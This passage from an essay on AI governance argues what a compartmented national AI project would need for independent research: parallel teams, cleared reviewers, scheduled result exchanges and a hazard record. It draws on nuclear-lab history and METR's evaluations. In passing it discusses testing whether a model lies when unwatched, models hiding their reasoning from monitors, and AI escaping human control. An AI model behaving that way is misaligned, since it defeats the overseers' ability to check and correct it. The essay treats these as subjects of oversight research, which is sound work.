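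METR had already had some trouble getting evidence at OpenAI. It and Redwood planned to spend two days on the Hugging Face investigation but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that they had drafted, edited and redacted the report partly with a concern that it might discourage companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. An evaluator can hold back a criticism for that reason even if its contract allows the criticism to be published.

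The largest redactions came in November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR complained that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

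ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that describing exactly what was speeding up the research would have been commercially damaging and might have provided "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would have increased the danger METR was worried about. He added that this assessment was separate from the new arrangement for embedded evaluators.

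METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, so the redactions kept nothing from the company's leaders but limited what legislators, other researchers and the public could weigh. In a government project, some of those people might decide whether the work continues. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to rely on an auditor's private judgement. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could verify. An accountant who certifies a company's books applies rules that other accountants know, but METR had to decide for itself what the evidence meant, and other experts would want to check that judgement.

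### When reviewers are cleared

A defender of compartments can answer that secrecy need not block criticism if the project gives some critics clearance. METR's record gives this some support. In May 2026, after reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report with access to non-public information, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". It criticised, among other things, the small sample and question framing of a staff survey the report used. METR published that verdict and still got wider access five months later.

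Reviewers can be compartmented too. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR's staff may therefore be unable to check each other's most sensitive work.

Clearing more people raises the risk of a leak. Suppose Larch's director gives two reviewers access to everything, and each of the three has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing a given flaw. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 66 per cent, up from 30 per cent for the director alone. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, the chance that someone who knows all of Larch's secrets will leak them rises from 1 per cent to about 3. That looks worthwhile unless a complete leak would be catastrophic, which it might be for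 some AI secrets.

Attackers also target reviewers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and systematically probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

A leak can harm safety as well as profits. In September, a press report claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. The company's chief scientist called the report confused, but he also worried that it could start an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If he was right, a critic who revealed a dangerous design in order to stop it could help it spread.

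Giving reviewers security clearance can let their criticism reach the person who decides, but that person can still reject it. In August 1943 a committee came to Chicago to consider a reactor that used heavy water. Szilard generally thought poorly of such committees, but he wrote that this one listened to everybody, and that the scientists felt for the first time that an unbiased group had heard them. The committee recommended that the design work continue and that an industrial company join the work at once. The project's leaders refused to let the laboratory approach any of the companies the committee had named, and they stopped the design work before the end of the month. By then, Szilard admits, Fermi and Wigner had concluded that the work was too badly organized to succeed.

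## What a compartmented project would need to add to gain independent research

Compartments keep teams apart, which is roughly what the exploration premise requires. But they don't reliably give two teams the same question, make the teams different, or get anyone to compare the answers, so a project would have to arrange all of that to gain independent research. Five additions would cover most of the gap: giving one question to two compartments, staffing the two differently, clearing a small review group to see all the work, exchanging results on a schedule, and keeping a shared record of hazards and failed approaches. The American nuclear weapons laboratories have tried some version of nearly all of these.

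### One question for two compartments

The project would first need to give the same problem to more than one compartment. Larch's director, for example, would tell two compartments to find out separately whether the current model lies when nothing indicates that it is being watched. Both teams would need access to the model and the question, but not to each other's methods. As before, sharing more information raises the risk of a leak. Suppose Larch has grown to 180 people, with thirty in each of its six compartments, and each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking. Doubling the number who know a secret from thirty to sixty then lowers the chance that it stays secret from 74 to 55 per cent.

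The United States founded and funded Livermore as a rival to Los Alamos. Livermore's first few designs failed when they were tested in 1953 and 1954, according to *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a National Academies study of the three American weapons laboratories. An impatient government might well have closed Livermore, but its designs began to work by 1955, and the two laboratories went on to hold more than 50 formal competitions. The study credits these competitions with much smaller and lighter warheads and with safer explosives. However, it relies heavily on the experience of laboratory experts and its own committee members, and nobody knows what a single laboratory with both budgets would have achieved.

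Accidental duplication is a poor substitute for deliberately giving two teams the same question. The Washington Post's *A hidden world, growing beyond control*, an investigation of American secret agencies nine years after the attacks of September 2001, counted 51 federal organizations and military commands that tracked money going to and from terrorist networks. Dennis Blair, then the director of national intelligence, told the newspaper that much apparent redundancy was really intelligence tailored to different customers, so many of the 51 may have been answering different questions. If they were instead repeating each other's work, it isn't clear that anyone had the job of noticing when they disagreed. John Vines, a retired general who had reviewed how the Pentagon tracked its most sensitive programmes, knew of no agency with the authority or a process to coordinate all this activity.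 At Larch, somebody would have to write the question down and name the two teams that would work on it.

### Different people and different tools

Staffing the two compartments with different kinds of people makes the assumption that they are independent valid. It reveals almost no new information, because it changes who works in each compartment but not what they are allowed to know. The drawback is slower recruitment, since the people who differ most from the existing staff may also take the longest to get security clearance.

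The weapons laboratories came to depend on such differences after 1992, when the United States stopped testing nuclear explosives and designers could no longer find their mistakes that way. Los Alamos and Livermore now rely on simulations, which according to the National Academies use different computer codes and physics, including different equations for how plutonium behaves. Both laboratories trust a result more when their simulations agree, and they try to find out why when they don't. Larch could imitate this by having each compartment write its own test questions and by choosing leaders who trained in different fields.

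People outside a specialty sometimes saw what the specialists had missed. Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the warheads' non-nuclear parts, overlooked a mathematical error in a safety mechanism despite its own reviews. A reviewer from Britain's weapons establishment, who hadn't worked on weapons systems, found it. In another case, someone who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it. The laboratories picked these examples for a committee that had asked about the value of review, so the examples can't show how often outsiders help.

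Differences of this kind also fade over time. Staff now move between the laboratories, and the government encourages them to share codes and methods, which has led some observers to worry about their independence. That independence was never complete. Sandia set up a second site in California to support Livermore's side of the competition, but the site still relied on teams in New Mexico for many components, such as radar, so a mistake by the radar group could affect both sides. Two compartments at Larch that filtered their data with Mara's software would have the same problem.

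The Soviet atomic programme mixed its staff more drastically. The CIA found that it had set up parallel research groups, one of which combined Germans and Soviets. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, calls the Germans' role controversial. The Moscow Times (2019) quotes his view that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without them but built it faster with their help. That is a reason to recruit people with different training, but it is little evidence of whether anyone learned anything by comparing the groups.

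### Six people who can see everything

A review group addresses the comparison premise by giving a few people access to everything. If each person's admission to one compartment counts as one grant of access, Larch's 180 people hold 180 grants when its six compartments are isolated, and 180 × 6, or 1,080, when everybody can see everything. Giving one reviewer from each compartment access to the other five adds 6 × 5, or 30 grants, for a total of 210, 19 per cent of the fully open figure.

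| Arrangement | Grants of access | Chance that one compartment's secrets stay safe | Chance that somebody who knows everything leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated compartments | 180 | 74% | 0% |
| Isolated compartments with six reviewers | 210 | 70% | 6% |
| Fully open | 1,080 | 16% | 84% |

The table leaves out the director and assumes everyone has the same 1 per cent chance of leaking, which understates the risk from reviewers. Spies choose whom to approach, and recruiting an ordinary researcher gets them a sixth of Larch's secrets, while recruiting a reviewer gets them all of it. The six reviewers therefore become the most valuable targets. If that raised each reviewer's chance of leaking to 5 per cent, the 6 per cent in the table would rise to 26 per cent.

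If only two compartments share a question, Larch could clear one reviewer from each for the other. This smaller version would add two access grants and leave nobody knowing everything. But those two reviewers would miss the problem that Mara could have caught, a test that had slipped into the training text, because her compartment has a different job.

The weapons laboratories' closest equivalent is the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, which dates from 2008. The director of Los Alamos or Livermore asks a team at the other laboratory to examine the warheads he is responsible for. The team uses its own models and reports directly to that director. No funding depends on the outcome, and some current and former directors think the process works because neither laboratory wins or loses. An earlier, more thorough version began in 1996 and had two independent teams review a single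 warhead, the W76, over multiple years. Smaller reviews replaced it because they seemed less cumbersome.

Reviewers would need time to study the other compartments and permission to take notes, as well as access. According to The Washington Post, only a handful of Pentagon officials, known as Super Users, were allowed to know about all of the department's secret activities, and two of them admitted that they couldn't keep up. One sat in a small dark room, forbidden to take notes, while programme after programme was shown on a screen. He wasn't remembering any of it, and eventually he yelled for the briefing to stop. Six compartments are far more manageable, but a reviewer who needed three weeks to understand each of the other five would still take fifteen weeks to review them all once.

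Another difficulty is that a reviewer from Ash who has read Birch's methods can't forget them when she returns to her own team, and a few hints from her could make the two teams alike. Sandia avoids some of this with a standing assessment team, whose members serve for up to three years and work outside the activities they review. The same arrangement would suit Larch, although after three years away, its reviewers might not know much about current research.

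Reviewers also need someone who will act on what they find. The weapons laboratories' reviewers sometimes recommended changes that the Air Force or Navy declined to make, perhaps because of cost. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with legal authority to stop a centralized AI project from training a model or giving it wider permissions. She also wants a procedure for technical dissent like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three, ideally from outside the critic's chain of command, reviews the objection. A surrogate can present the case so that the critic stays anonymous. Anonymity may be harder to protect in a compartmented project, because if only thirty people know enough to make an objection, the critic is much easier to identify.

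### Exchanging results on a schedule

The fourth addition is a set date for sharing results, which also serves the comparison premise. Ash and Birch would work apart for, say, three months and then show each other what they found. Because the date is set, no one would have to prove that Birch's job requires Ash's findings. Sharing on a schedule would also damage the exploration premise less than constant sharing would. In the route experiment, groups that shared every third round kept more variety than groups that shared constantly.

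During the Cold War, when a test fell short of what its designers expected, all three weapons laboratories saw the data and looked for the flaw. The laboratories otherwise reviewed each other's work fairly rarely, but one such review stopped a large mistake. Livermore had begun testing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion when Los Alamos showed that the idea wasn't feasible. Los Alamos could do this because it had enough expertise of its own to judge the physics and was allowed to examine Livermore's work. A scheduled exchange might have produced the same answer sooner, before Livermore had spent so much on the idea.

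The laboratories also had a bad experience with such a meeting. In the competition to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, held after nuclear testing had ended, each team had to criticise the other's design in front of a large audience that included officials from the Defense Department and the agency that runs the laboratories. The criticism improved both designs, but it caused resentment at the laboratories that lasted for years. Congress cancelled the programme before anyone had built a prototype. The National Academies concluded that the competing experts should have been able to criticise each other's work, and to answer, before the designs went to officials. At Larch the researchers should therefore meet first without the director, who controls their budgets.

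### When a result gives away the method

For some questions, the teams can share results while keeping their methods secret, which would make these exchanges easier for a security office to accept. Suppose Ash and Birch each judge whether the model is lying in the same 1,000 transcripts, and hand over only their yes-or-no verdicts. If each is wrong one time in five, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 320 transcripts. Larch then knows that at least that many verdicts are wrong, without either team having learned how the other's detector works.

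When two teams disagree about which transcripts contain lies, their verdicts alone don't show which team is wrong. To find out, somebody must establish independently which transcripts contain lies, or examine the teams' methods. Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed for a long time about the behaviour of plutonium, and they settled some of their differences only after a close study of how each laboratory's approach did and didn't fit the data. So the two teams could swap verdicts to find disagreements, and the reviewers could look at methods only where the verdicts clash.

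Some results can't be separated from the method. A team can't report that an approach failed, for example, without naming the approach. If Ash announces that its detector works even on models that don't write out their reasoning, it reveals that Larch has such a model, which may be the project's most sensitive fact. If a secret is as short as Amodei's one-line equation, a competent researcher may be able to guess it from what it improved and under which conditions. A thousand verdicts probably won't let anyone copy a detector, but with enough of them a thief could train an imitation by distillation.

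There is no settled rule for which results are safe to share. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, include the protection of algorithmic secrets among about 400 research questions they think still need better answers. At Larch, the reviewers would probably decide, because only they can know what the other team would learn from a given result.

### A record of hazards and failed approaches

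The fifth addition is a lasting record of hazards and failed approaches. It helps with the comparison premise, because a team can learn from another's mistakes without knowing whom to ask. It also reduces some of the waste under the exploration premise, because fewer teams repeat a dead end. Everyone at Larch should see the hazards, with the kind of explanation that the operators at Chernobyl never got, but the failed approaches need to go only to the reviewers and to the leaders of teams working on the same question.

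Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, an American intelligence system that dates from 1959 and carries news of imminent threats to the President and other top officials. In its first year, the time needed to get critical intelligence to the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to an account from 1979, any government official could write a warning, and the National Security Agency then sent it to every intended recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities to a project's leaders. Larch would also need its version to carry warnings between compartments. Anyone with a warning could send it to one office, which would work out which other compartments were at risk, a job nobody had at Oak Ridge.

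There is less precedent for sharing failed approaches. The closest is the weapons laboratories' habit of sharing failed tests, but they could easily tell that a bomb had failed, even when they didn't know why. Larch would need a second team's result before it listed a method as failed.

People also have to read the record. American analysts were producing 50,000 intelligence reports a year when The Washington Post investigated, and readers routinely ignored many of them. Larch's 180 staff would write far fewer, but a researcher who receives twenty warnings a week will soon stop opening them. The record would also be worth stealing, and a thief could learn from the hazards where the model breaks. It would therefore be sensible to store its two halves separately.

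### National teams in a joint project

A joint project of several countries might get the first two additions without really planning to, if each partner brought its own researchers and insisted on its own compartment. But partners might not have teams to bring. The main proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives other countries real influence over only a few decisions and leaves daily operations to the United States, which would presumably decide who researches what. Barnett and Scher consider it an open question how an American project could bring in other AI projects, at home or abroad.

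National teams could differ in useful ways. Their members would have trained at different universities and perhaps built their own models before joining, and each team might well want its own answer on whether the shared model was safe. The error that the British reviewer found in Sandia's work is a small example of what an ally can notice.

Comparing the answers would be harder. If two national teams are each wrong one time in five, independently, then on any given question each has a 16 per cent chance of being wrong where its ally is right. A laboratory director may accept that, but a minister who has to defend the country's contribution to the budget may not want the comparison made. Partners might also fear that a comparison would show how far behind they were, or give an ally's companies a commercial advantage. Even wartime allies have withheld research from each other, as the United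 States did in 1943 when it restricted what it would share with Britain about the atomic bomb.

Even agencies of one government can find this difficult. In the early 1960s the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran American spy satellites, had separate programmes for the Air Force, the CIA and the Navy. Air & Space Magazine's *The Coldest Warriors* says intense competition followed, some of it brilliantly constructive and some intensely destructive.

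The partners would do better to agree on comparisons before any of them has an embarrassing result. A founding treaty could list the questions that two national teams must both answer and the dates on which they exchange results. It could also let each country hear criticism of its own work before the others do, much as the director of Los Alamos hears Livermore's assessment first. If partners are to control only a few decisions, they would do well to ask for the right to commission a second opinion on safety.

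### What the security compartments still contribute

A sceptic can object that a project with all five additions has deliberately built parallel teams. Managers chose the question, the staff, the reviewers and the dates. The security compartments contributed only the separation, which an open laboratory could have achieved by asking two teams not to talk. The four groups that made images of a black hole, for example, worked separately without security compartments.

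Separation is hard to create in an open organization. People eat together, use the same code and expect help from one another, and a researcher who has been stuck for a month has every reason to ask the team down the corridor how it solved the problem. A manager who forbids this has to justify the rule and keep enforcing it. The telescope teams had to stay separate only until their images were ready. Los Alamos and Livermore are in different states and have been rivals since 1952, yet there is still concern that shared codes and staff moves will erode their independence. A compartmented project already has the locked rooms, the separate files and the habit of not asking, so keeping Ash and Birch apart for two years takes very little extra effort.

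The saving is smaller than it looks. An open Larch would have to separate only the sixty people in its two parallel teams, and only until the exchange. A compartmented Larch separates all 180, including people like Mara and Ash who badly need to talk, and then needs reviewers and a hazard record to repair some of the damage. Its security office may also resist opening the compartments on the agreed date. The saving doesn't justify adopting compartments, but a single national project would almost certainly have them anyway, so it might as well assign two of them the same question.
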